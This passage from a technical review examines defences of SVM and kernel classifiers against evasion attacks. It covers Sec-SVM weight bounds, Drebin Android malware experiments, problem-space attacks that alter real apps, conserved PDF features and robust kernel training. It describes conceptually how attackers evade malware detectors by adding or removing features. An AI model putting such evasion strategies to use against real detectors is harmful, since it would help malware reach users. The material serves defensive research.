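Capping the weights works because the hinge loss penalises every malicious training example that scores below 1. With b = 0, an app needs at least two features with positive weights to reach that score if the cap is 0.5, and at least ten if the cap is 0.1. Training therefore has to spread the evidence over many features, including redundant ones. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity, since a classifier that uses only a few features is compact but easy to evade. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not help, because the scores would shrink in proportion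 and the attacker would need as many changes as before.

Demontis and colleagues could have added a penalty on the largest weight to the training objective, which by Xu and colleagues' theorem is the right penalty for a total budget in the sum norm. They preferred bounds on the weights because a designer can set them separately for each feature. The training problem stays convex, and they solve it by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, moving any weight outside its bounds back to the nearest bound after each step. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao had already capped every weight in 2009, although Demontis and colleagues present the link between the largest weight and security as new to the field.

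The upper bound limits how much an attacker can gain by removing a feature, which helps only if the feature's weight is positive. The lower bound limits the gain from adding a feature, which helps only if the weight is negative. If the lower bound is −0.1, an attacker who can only add features needs at least 50 additions to bring a score of 5 down to 0. Demontis and colleagues' tuning procedure chose tighter bounds for negative weights than for positive ones. As a result, the best simulated attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, while the best attacks on the other classifiers mostly added them.

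### The Drebin experiment

Drebin examines an app without running it, which takes little enough computing power to do on a phone. It extracts features from the app's compiled code and from its manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. One feature might record whether the app requests permission to send text messages, and another whether the code contains a particular network address. Drebin also shows the user which features contributed most to its decision.

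The data consisted of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. The apps had more than a million distinct features. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 random apps, gave the simulated attacker another 30,000 to train a substitute classifier, and tested on the rest. They measured the detection rate, the share of malicious apps caught, with the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of benign apps.

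The experiments compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary linear SVM and with an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs. Each member of the ensemble learned from a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features, and the ensemble averaged their scores. Averaging linear classifiers produces another linear classifier with averaged weights, which tend to be more even. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had proposed this kind of defence in 2010.

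Some of the simulated attackers had perfect or limited knowledge, as in the PDF experiment, and others used mimicry. A mimicry attacker here knows the features but not the learning algorithm, and makes malicious apps resemble benign ones by changing the features whose frequencies differ most between the two.

Some attackers could only add features, while others could also remove code features. Demontis and colleagues never let an attacker remove manifest features, because an app needs its permissions to function.

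They chose the bounds that maximised the ordinary detection rate plus 0.01 times the average detection rate under simulated attack. They kept the factor small because they wanted to lose little ordinary detection. Zhang and colleagues' criterion for choosing features has the same form.

### Two changes against fifteen

Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen to fall to the same level. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5.

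Most of the difference comes from the weights. On average, the largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Changing the ordinary SVM's heaviest feature therefore moves the score about as far as changing five of Sec-SVM's heaviest features.

Without attacks, the ensemble had the highest detection rate, above 96%, with the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM slightly behind. Under targeted attacks, however, the ensemble's detection rate fell faster than Sec-SVM's. Random averaging evens out the weights but does not limit how large they can be.

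Demontis and colleagues also ran about 1,500 malicious apps through a commercial obfuscation tool and tested the detectors on the disguised apps. Such tools disguise code to protect it from copying, without using any information about the detector. The ensemble and Sec-SVM did about equally well, the ordinary SVM was usually somewhat worse, and no detection rate fell below 90%. A defender facing only this kind of disguise would have little reason to prefer Sec-SVM to the ensemble.

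With enough changes, even the mimicry attacker gave malicious apps almost the same features as benign ones. Demontis and colleagues note that no learning algorithm can then separate the two classes, and they attribute the weakness to the choice of features. They also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, because the attacker could not remove them, but it detected much less malware than the full version even without an attack.

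### Do even explanations indicate robustness?

Simulating attacks on a detector takes a lot of computation, especially if the detector is nonlinear. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, looked for an indicator of robustness that takes less computation. They calculated how much each feature contributed to an app's score and how evenly these contributions were spread.

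For a linear classifier, the contribution of feature j is wⱼxⱼ, so a feature that the app lacks contributes nothing. For a curved boundary, they multiplied each feature by the gradient of the score, or averaged gradients along a path from an empty app to the real one. One of their two measures of evenness ranks the m largest contributions by absolute size and computes the share F(k) of the total that the top k hold. The evenness is then

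2/(m − 1) × (m − Σₖ F(k))

which is 1 if all contributions are equal and 0 if a single feature makes up the whole total. Suppose two apps each have four features that contribute a total of 8. If the contributions are 2, 2, 2 and 2, the evenness is 1. If they are 5, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.5. Removing the top feature lowers the first app's score by 2 and the second's by 5.

Melis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary linear SVM, an RBF SVM and two other linear classifiers. They used the Drebin apps, which date from 2010 to 2012, and a second set of about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. In both sets, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the others when there was no attack, but it was the hardest to evade. An attacker with full knowledge who could only add features had to add more than 20 on average to evade it.

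Two malicious apps illustrate the connection between evenness and resistance to evasion. The first sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Its ten largest contributions each made up about 3.4% to 3.5% of the total in Sec-SVM, and about 3.5% to 10.4% in the RBF SVM. Evenness was 73% for Sec-SVM and 46% for the RBF SVM, which was much easier to evade. For the second app, the two classifiers had similar evenness (63% and 61%) and took a similar number of additions to evade (39 and 31).

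Across many apps, robustness rose with this measure of evenness. On the Drebin apps, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, depending on the classifier. On the newer apps, it was generally weaker. Melis and colleagues write that every result on the newer apps was significant at the 1% level, but their table contradicts this for ridge regression, a linear classifier whose correlation was only 0.18.

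These correlations compare different apps under the same classifier, so they are only indirect evidence that evenness makes a classifier robust. An attacker who adds features to an app to evade a linear detector can choose from nearly the same list of negatively weighted features for every app, so the apps differ mainly in the score the attacker has to overcome. An app with many malicious features may have both a high score and an even explanation, and the high score alone would make it harder to evade. Melis and colleagues also found that classifiers with more even explanations tended to detect more malware under attack. That supports using evenness to screen candidate models, but a designer should still simulate attacks on the chosen one.

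### Does the protection survive in real apps?

The results so far are counts of changes to a list of features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, asked whether such counts reflect the effort of altering a working program. They set four requirements for a realistic attack: the attacker must be able to make every change, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the disguise must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code.

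A real attack can succeed only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. Even when such a change exists, it may not work in practice, because there may be no program with exactly the resulting features.

But a single edit to a program can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended ones side-effect features, and these can move the score in either direction. If an edit adds 20 features, ten with weight −0.5 and ten with weight zero, the score drops by 5. The bound for Sec-SVM still holds, since the attacker has changed at least ten features, but doing so took only one edit.

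Pierazzi and colleagues tested Drebin and Sec-SVM on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They assumed an attacker who knew the trained classifier and only added material to malicious apps. They evaded both detectors with every app that their software altered successfully. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software failed. They blame those failures on bugs in a research tool rather than on either detector.

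Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than the ordinary SVM did, over 50 on average. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM closely resembled those that evaded the ordinary SVM on general statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection Sec-SVM provides.

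Their results also suggest that, without an attack, Sec-SVM falls further behind an ordinary SVM in detecting malware than Demontis and colleagues had reported. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330, or about 90%, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%.

Different settings may explain part of this gap. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the weights at 0.25, half the largest weight in the 2017 experiment. They chose this cap by allowing a loss of at most 2% in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank malicious apps above benign ones across all thresholds. A classifier can rank apps well and still miss many malicious ones at a particular threshold. Demontis and colleagues compared detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, whereas these counts come from each classifier's own threshold. Lowering Sec-SVM's threshold would catch some of the missed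 apps but also cause more false alarms.

### Is a higher cost to the attacker worth having?

Before Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM, Demontis and colleagues wrote that their approach was "clearly not bulletproof" and that its performance against attackers with perfect or limited knowledge could be unsatisfying. They argued for it because evasion would take many more carefully chosen changes. A defence that requires this extra effort can be worth using even if a skilled attacker will eventually evade it.

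They had two reasons to think the extra changes would matter. One was that altering many features risks breaking the app or leaving obvious traces. Pierazzi and colleagues' results are strong evidence against this, because automation made the extra changes easy to make and the altered apps still looked normal. The team checked that the apps still worked by installing and starting each one on an emulator, which would expose serious damage but not every fault.

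The other reason was that attackers rarely know the trained classifier. Demontis and colleagues recommend frequent retraining and varied data collection to stop attackers from learning its details. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge, arguing that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Their result therefore shows that Sec-SVM fails against a well-informed attacker with good tools, but not how much it would slow down an attacker who has to guess the weights.

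Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much ordinary detection the defender gives up. In the 2017 experiment, Sec-SVM lost so little that even modest protection would justify using it. If the loss is closer to the 20 percentage points in Pierazzi and colleagues' counts, the defender lets through many ordinary malicious apps to delay a few determined attackers, and the ordinary SVM or the ensemble is probably the better choice.

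### Features the attacker has to keep

A cap on weights treats all features alike unless the designer sets different bounds, but some features are much harder to change than others because the malware depends on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies such features in malicious PDF files. An attacker cannot change a conserved feature on its own without breaking the malicious function. If a PDF's attack depends on a script, the presence of the script may be such a feature.

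Like Pierazzi and colleagues, Tong and colleagues asked whether training against changes to the features protects against working malicious files, but they tested four RBF SVMs instead of Sec-SVM. Two of these detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use a PDF's structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a PDF's content and metadata, one with numerical features and one with only yes/no features.

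Their defence was to retrain the detector repeatedly. In each round, they attacked it with altered malicious examples and added the successful ones to the training data with the correct label. They stopped when the attack found nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. In one version, the simulated attacker changed the features directly, with a penalty that grew with the squared Euclidean distance. In another, the attacker also had to leave the conserved features alone. For comparison, they retrained detectors with EvadeML, an existing automated attack that produces working malicious PDFs.

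They then tested each detector with EvadeML on 100 malicious files. The table shows the percentage of files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature changes | Feature changes, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

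The dash marks a combination that does not exist, because Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes/no values. The EvadeML entry in the last row repeats the original result because there were no successful attacks to retrain on.

For the two structural detectors, training on unrestricted feature changes still let about a third of the files evade detection. Holding the conserved features fixed during training prevented most of these evasions. Without an attack, both versions detected less malware at very low false-alarm rates, but the restricted version lost much less. Unrestricted changes train the classifier on malicious files that could not work, which reduces its accuracy on real benign files.

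Only eight of SL2013's roughly 6,000 features and seven of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Standard feature selection missed most of them. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear SVM on SL2013's data and tuned it to keep eight features, only three of the eight were conserved, and the classifier was easy to evade. A feature, such as whether a PDF names its author, can distinguish malicious from benign files very well just because malware writers have not bothered to change it.

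Using only the conserved features is not a good solution either. For SL2013, such a classifier withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 4%. For the yes/no version of PDFRate, a custom attack that exploited a flaw in the feature extraction always defeated such a classifier. A detector that used all the features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98% of the same files.

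The detectors retrained with EvadeML often did poorly against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, they caught none of the altered files in most cases, while the detectors retrained with conserved features caught all of them. Training on one realistic attack can therefore protect against a narrower range of attacks than training on a simplified attacker with the right restrictions. However, the test used only 100 files, so the difference between 87% and 96% is nine files, and all the malicious files came from one public collection.

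A designer who knows which features the malware needs could let Sec-SVM give them large positive weights and keep the bounds on the other weights tight. Suppose an app scores 5, of which 3 comes from features the attacker cannot remove. Even if the attacker removes every other malicious feature, the score is still 3. With a lower bound of −0.1 on the remaining weights, the attacker would have to add at least 30 features to reach zero. Demontis and colleagues suggest varying the bounds in this way, but they warn that it may be very difficult to work out which features are harder to manipulate. If so, they consider equal bounds safer.

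### Ruling out evasion by addition

Setting every lower bound to zero would rule out negative weights and make the detector monotone, meaning that adding features could never lower the score. An attack that only adds material, like Pierazzi and colleagues', could not make it relabel a malicious app as benign, however many features each edit changed.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* that ordinary linear detectors are weak because a linear score is a sum, so added benign features can outweigh malicious evidence that is still present. Sec-SVM's cap slows this down but does not prevent it. They cite a proof by Gimenez and co-workers that a detector withstands all such additions if and only if its score never falls when features are added.

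The drawback is that benign features no longer count as evidence that a program is harmless. Incer and co-workers built a monotone detector for Windows malware and reported a drop of about 13% in the detection rate. Herzog and colleagues try to avoid this loss with a neural network whose final score is monotone, and none of the five families of attack they tested evaded it. The guarantee covers only added features, so it does not protect against an attacker who can remove or disguise malicious ones.

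Herzog and colleagues also point out a problem that evenly spread weights cannot solve. Detectors like Sec-SVM use a list of features fixed at training time, usually limited to 10,000, a figure that comes from the Sec-SVM paper. Among about 225,000 Google Play apps, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A list of 10,000 features covered only 27% of a typical app's features in that period. Demontis and colleagues and Pierazzi and colleagues both split their apps at random rather than by date, so neither experiment shows how Sec-SVM performs on new kinds of app.

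The published figures do not clearly rank Sec-SVM among SVM variants, because the experiments used different apps, thresholds and attacks. Of the three kinds of SVM that Melis and colleagues compared, Sec-SVM was the most robust to added features but slightly worse than the other two at ordinary detection. A common test would make such comparisons more reliable. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes ELSA-RAMD, an open competition benchmark for Android malware detectors, as the first to set shared assumptions for such tests.

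## How does robust training work with kernels?

A linear SVM such as Sec-SVM has one weight for each input feature, so the defender can calculate what each change is worth to the attacker. A kernel SVM is linear only in kernel space. Its score is still w·φ(x) + b, but the attacker changes x, and the effect on φ(x) depends on where x started. The worst-case loss of a training example is

the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − y(w·φ(x + δ) + b))

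which has no closed form for most kernels. Training stays convex in w and b, as it does for any uncertainty set, but the objective itself is hard to compute because a search for the worst δ can get stuck.

Robust training can also change the form of the solution. An ordinary kernel SVM is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training example, because its loss depends on the score only at those examples. The worst-case loss depends on the score at every point the attacker can reach. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, point out that the best classifier may therefore not be a finite sum of kernel functions.

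Most of the defences below avoid both problems by letting the attacker move the image φ(x) in kernel space instead of moving x.

### The theorem in kernel space

Suppose the attacker can shift the images of the training examples by a combined distance of at most c. Xu and colleagues prove that if no hyperplane in kernel space separates the two classes, then for every w and b

worst-case hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖

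where ‖w‖ is the length of w in kernel space. The proof is the same as for their linear theorem, and so is the consequence: standard training already gives some protection, here against disturbances in kernel space.

The condition fails for the most popular kernel, the RBF (or Gaussian) kernel, because a hyperplane in kernel space can always separate distinct training points, whatever their labels. Xu and colleagues note that the formula is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

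A case with one input feature shows what goes wrong. Let 0 be a benign training point and 2 a malicious one, with γ = 1 and a large C. The SVM's score is

f(x) = 1.02 (k(x, 2) − k(x, 0))

The two points score −1 and 1, the boundary is at x = 1, and ‖w‖ is 1.43. For c = 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.71, which is correct for this w because both points lie exactly on the margin. Multiplying w by 3.5 leaves the boundary in place but changes the scores to −3.5 and 3.5, so a shift of 0.5 can no longer bring either point inside the margin. The worst-case loss is then zero, but the formula gives 2.5. On separable data, minimising the penalised loss is therefore a different problem from minimising the worst-case loss.

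### How far an input change moves the image

A budget in kernel space means little until the defender knows which input changes it covers. The squared distance between the images of x and x′ is

k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

In their lemma, Xu and colleagues assume that the squared distance between the images of x and x′ in the kernel's feature space is at most h(‖x − x′‖₂²), where h is a continuous, non-decreasing function with h(0) = 0. Changing an input by δ then moves its image by at most √h(‖δ‖₂²). They note that any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs meets this condition.

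With some kernels, a small change to an input can move its image far in feature space. One example is the kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Any change to an input, however small, then moves its image by √2, and the SVM gives every input outside the training set the same score.

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so an input change of length r moves the image by exactly

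√(2 − 2exp(−γr²))

With γ = 1, the distances are:

| Input change r | Distance the image moves |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.40 |

A small change moves the image a distance roughly proportional to r. As r grows, further increases add less and less to that distance, which always stays below √2, or about 1.41.

A defender who wants to withstand input changes of up to ε can therefore draw a ball of radius ε′ = √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)) around each image. The ball contains the image of every permitted input. If the whole ball is on the correct side of the hyperplane, no permitted change can flip the label.

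### Why the ball is too cautious

The ball also contains points that are not the image of any input. Under a Gaussian kernel, every image has length 1, so all images lie on the unit sphere, while the ball extends inside and outside it. The kernel-space attacker moves a point straight towards the hyperplane, which usually takes it off the sphere.

In the example, the image of the malicious point 2 is 0.70 from the hyperplane. The nearest point on the hyperplane is halfway between the two training images and has length 0.71, so no input produces it. A ball of radius 0.70 covers input changes of up to 0.53. The kernel-space attacker can use this radius to lower the score from 1 to 0. A real attacker who changes the input by 0.53 lowers the score only to 0.65, and would need a change of 1 to reach the boundary.

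A narrower kernel makes the bound more conservative. In the example, the boundary stays at x = 1 for every γ, but the largest input change that the ball covers before it touches the hyperplane falls from 0.93 at γ = 0.1 to 0.27 at γ = 4.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues state that for kernels of this type, the worst change in the input and the worst change in the ball have equal effects. The example contradicts this. Their proof treats every point of kernel space as a limit of images of single inputs, but kernel space also contains weighted sums of images, such as the halfway point above. The ball is still sufficient for a defence, because its worst change is at least as harmful as any input change it covers.

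The ball also limits how strong an attacker the defender can plan for. Any two images in feature space are less than √2 apart, so balls of radius 0.71 around them always overlap, even if the inputs are very different. The robust hinge losses of one malicious and one benign example then add up to at least 2. A classifier with w = 0 achieves that total for every pair, so training returns w = 0 whatever the data. This happens once the input change ε exceeds about 0.54/√γ. To withstand larger changes, the defender must choose a smaller γ and accept a less flexible boundary.

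### Choosing the kernel to suit the attack

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, keep ordinary training and adjust its settings to the expected attack. They argue that few people use robust optimisation or game models in practice because these methods have demanding theoretical requirements, are complex to implement and scale poorly. In a doctoral thesis, Russu (2017) aims for secure learning algorithms that need no more computation than ordinary ones.

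For a linear classifier, the main setting is the regulariser. Russu and colleagues report that matching the regulariser to the kind of evasion attack greatly improves security. This follows from the linear theorem, in which the attacker's norm determines the right penalty on the weights.

They find the choice of kernel crucial for a kernel machine, and the displacement formula may explain why. The Gaussian kernel uses Euclidean distance. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), uses the sum norm, so changing an input by δ moves its image in feature space by √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₁)).

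Suppose one attacker changes one feature by 1 and another changes 100 features by 0.1 each. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 1, so a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.1 moves the sample's image in feature space by 0.44 in both cases. A Laplacian kernel with the same γ moves it by 0.44 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. If the defender expects attackers to change only a few features, a ball in the Laplacian kernel's space describes those attacks better, because it doesn't also have to cover small changes to every feature.

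Russu and colleagues also give the two kinds of error different costs. The SVM then minimises

½‖w‖² + C₊ Σ (hinge loss of malicious examples) + C₋ Σ (hinge loss of benign examples)

The standard SVM algorithm can also solve the robust training problem with kernels, so training takes about as much computation as it does for an ordinary SVM, apart from the search for good settings. With suitable cost and kernel parameters, the boundary reportedly encloses the legitimate data more closely.

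Enclosure matters because an RBF SVM's score is close to the offset b far from the training data. In the one-feature example, b is zero and the SVM classes every input below 1 as benign, including −5, which resembles nothing in the training data. Raising C₊ relative to C₋ tends to increase b. With b = 0.2 and the same w, the SVM classes only inputs between −1.28 and 0.87 as benign. An attacker then has to imitate known benign inputs, because the SVM classes anything far from the training data as malicious. The drawback is that it also blocks unusual legitimate inputs.

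Russu and colleagues tested these choices on spam and PDF malware, and the results supported their analysis. The method has a practical advantage over the ones below because anyone with an SVM library can apply it. But its objective contains no attack budget, so the defender can find out how large a change the classifier can withstand only by simulating attacks.

### Adversarial training with random features

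Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, put the ball directly into the training objective. Their method, adv-SVM, gives every training example its own ball of radius ε′ and solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε′‖w‖)

where n is the number of training examples. This is the robust hinge loss for a linear SVM, moved to kernel space. The loss depends only on the scores of the training examples and on ‖w‖, so the solution is again a finite sum of kernel functions. Wu and colleagues call the objective equivalent to the min–max problem, which is true for changes within the ball. For real input changes it is an upper bound.

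Computing all the kernel values for n examples with d features takes on the order of n²d operations. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues use random features. For the Gaussian kernel, one draws a random direction ω from a normal distribution and a random phase β between 0 and 2π. The product

2 cos(ω·x + β) cos(ω·x′ + β)

then equals k(x, x′) on average, and averaging over many draws gives a good approximation.

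Each training step picks a random example and a random feature. If the example has a positive robust loss, the algorithm does two things:

- It adds the new feature to the classifier, with a coefficient of η C y √2 cos(ω·x + β), where η is the step size.
- It multiplies all earlier coefficients by 1 − η(1 + ε′C/‖f‖), where ‖f‖ is the current length of the weight vector.

In ordinary training, the factor in the second step is 1 − η. With η = 0.01, C = 1, ε′ = 0.5 and ‖f‖ = 1, robust training shrinks the earlier coefficients by 1.5% per step instead of 1%. To save memory, the algorithm stores only the random seed for each feature and recreates the feature when needed.

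Wu and colleagues state that t steps take td operations. However, the printed algorithm computes each new example's score from all the earlier random features, so td is closer to the number of operations in a single late step. They also prove that the squared error of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes that ‖f‖ is at least ε′C, although training starts at f = 0. This version of the paper corrects an error in the conference version's derivation of the objective.

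The experiments included 12,000 photos of cars and trucks from the CIFAR10 collection and 200,000 images of the digits 0 and 4. Wu and colleagues compared adv-SVM with an ordinary kernel SVM that used the same random-feature algorithm, and with Zhou and colleagues' free-range linear SVM at C_f = 0.1. They tested the classifiers against four attacks. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD takes ten smaller ones. C&W looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and ZOO uses only the classifier's confidence. The table shows accuracy, with results for the better version of adv-SVM, which uses a constant step size.

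| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks, ordinary kernel SVM | 75.7% | 65.1% | 63.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Cars and trucks, free-range linear SVM | 73.7% | 70.0% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Cars and trucks, adv-SVM | 75.2% | 74.7% | 66.4% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| Digits, ordinary kernel SVM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Digits, free-range linear SVM | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
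| Digits, adv-SVM | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and adv-SVM is the most accurate classifier under every attack. But on the photos, the benefit is much smaller against attacks stronger than FGSM, at about three percentage points against PGD and two against ZOO. Under C&W and ZOO, all three classifiers are close to guessing. On the digits, the gain against C&W is larger, at six points. But C&W searches for the smallest change that succeeds, so accuracy under this attack means little without a limit on the size of the change.

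The training budget and the attack also use different norms. Wu and colleagues train against changes of bounded Euclidean length, while FGSM changes each of the 3,072 features of a CIFAR10 photo by up to 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Training against a Euclidean ball large enough to contain all of these changes would collapse to w = 0 unless γ were below about 0.095.

Robust training took about as long as training the ordinary kernel SVM, roughly 20 minutes on the photos and just under an hour on the digits. The linear method needed about 10 hours on the photos and more than 40 on the digits, but Wu and colleagues solved the linear problem with a general-purpose convex optimisation package, so this is not a fair comparison of the two defences. The timings do show that adding the ball to a fast kernel algorithm hardly slows it down.

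Random features also weaken the theoretical protection, because the displacement formula holds for the exact kernel, while the trained classifier uses an approximation whose score can change faster. Wu and colleagues used 1,024 random features. Yadav and colleagues later found that classifiers built on random Gaussian features have low robust accuracy with few features, and that this accuracy rises steadily as features are added. Their tests on ten-class data used 10,000 to 60,000 features.

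### Adversarial changes in kernel regression

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use the same ball for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their method is not an SVM, and they leave classification to future work. Let δ be the radius of the ball. The attacker can shift a prediction by up to δ‖f‖ in either direction and chooses the direction that increases the error. Training therefore solves

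minimise (1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)²

Kernel ridge regression, the standard method, minimises the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² plus λ‖f‖². The robust version puts the penalty inside the square, so its effect depends on the size of the errors. If the hinge loss replaces the squared error, the worst case over the ball becomes Wu and colleagues' robust loss.

The algorithm uses an identity for positive numbers a and c:

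(a + c)² = the minimum over η between 0 and 1 of a²/η + c²/(1 − η)

For a = 3 and c = 1, the minimum is at η = 0.75, where the two terms are 12 and 4 and sum to 16. In training, a is the error on an example and c is δ‖f‖. With a fixed η for each example, the problem becomes a weighted kernel ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues alternate between solving this regression and updating the weights. Each example's new weight is 1 + δ‖f‖/|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, so examples that the model fits well count more and outliers count less. A small constant prevents division by zero.

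Each round takes on the order of n³ operations, the same as ordinary kernel ridge regression, and the method usually converges within a few rounds. Ribeiro and colleagues mention approximations that would reduce the computation for large data sets but did not test them.

Robust kernel training can also be useful when there is no attacker. The best λ for kernel ridge regression depends on how noisy the data are, so practitioners usually choose it by cross-validation. The robust version with δ proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, achieves a similar error bound without knowledge of the noise. A defender would instead keep δ fixed, because attackers do not become weaker as the training set grows.

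Ribeiro and colleagues used the Abalone data, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish, to compare the method with kernel ridge regression and with training against input changes. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

| Training | No attack | Euclidean change up to 0.1 | Change up to 0.1 in every feature |
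|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Kernel-space ball, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Kernel-space ball, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kernel-space ball, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input changes, Euclidean norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input changes, maximum norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

A small ball improves the predictions under attack and lowers R² very little when there is no attack. A larger ball protects best against the strongest attack but lowers R² from 0.57 to 0.38 when there is no attack, as expected from a conservative defence.

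Training against input changes hardly helped, which is surprising because an exact solution would have the lowest possible worst-case error on the training data against the same attack. The baseline was therefore probably far from its optimum. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the kernel-space problem is easier to optimise. The baseline may also have trained against a weaker attack, since their text gives a radius of 0.05 and their table gives 0.1. The experiment is good evidence that kernel-space training works better than ordinary ridge regression, but weak evidence that it beats well-executed training on input changes.

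The displacement formula correctly converts δ into an input change, but the paper's table of equivalent radii has δ where it should have δ². For a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.07, but the table's expression gives 0.23, which overstates the protection. The paper also wrongly cites Russu and colleagues' work on evasion as a defence against label attacks.

### Penalising the slope instead

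Yadav and colleagues consider the kernel-space ball "often over-conservative" and return to changes in the input. They approximate the score near each training example by a straight line. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the score on that line can drop by at most ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes in all features. For two classes, training solves

minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

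This method uses kernel logistic regression rather than an SVM because its derivation needs a twice-differentiable loss, and the hinge loss is not differentiable at its kink.

The problem is convex, and its solution is again a finite sum. Each training example now contributes its kernel function and that function's slope in every feature, so 10,000 images of 784 pixels require 7.85 million coefficients instead of 10,000. The algorithm works on small random batches. It moves a simulated change for each example in the batch along the current slope, clips the change to ±ε, and updates the classifier on the changed examples. For more than two classes, Yadav and colleagues reduce the number of coefficients, but the problem is then no longer convex.

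The straight line can be as misleading as the ball, but in the opposite direction. In the one-feature example, the score has a slope of only 0.07 at the malicious point 2. For an input change of 0.53, the line gives a lowest score of 0.96 and the ball gives 0, while the true value is 0.65. The slope penalty is accurate for small changes, but it can miss a steep drop in the score a little further away.

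Yadav and colleagues report that this training improves robust accuracy, but on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it produced the least accurate of their models when there was no attack.

Yadav and colleagues also compared kernel methods without robust training. On KMNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters in ten classes, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 40/255. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while the Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% and Gaussian kernel ridge regression 12.5%. This gap may come from different kernel widths as well as different losses, because they picked each model's settings for the best accuracy without an attack and searched a narrower range of widths for logistic regression than for the other two methods.

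In their results, robust accuracy depended heavily on kernel width and was higher for narrower kernels. It was also higher for less smooth kernels, such as the Laplacian. According to Yadav and colleagues, Han and Rubinstein found in 2017 that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness makes Gaussian SVMs much harder to evade by gradient descent. The kernel-space bound suggests instead that narrower kernels are less robust, because with a larger γ the same input change moves the image further.

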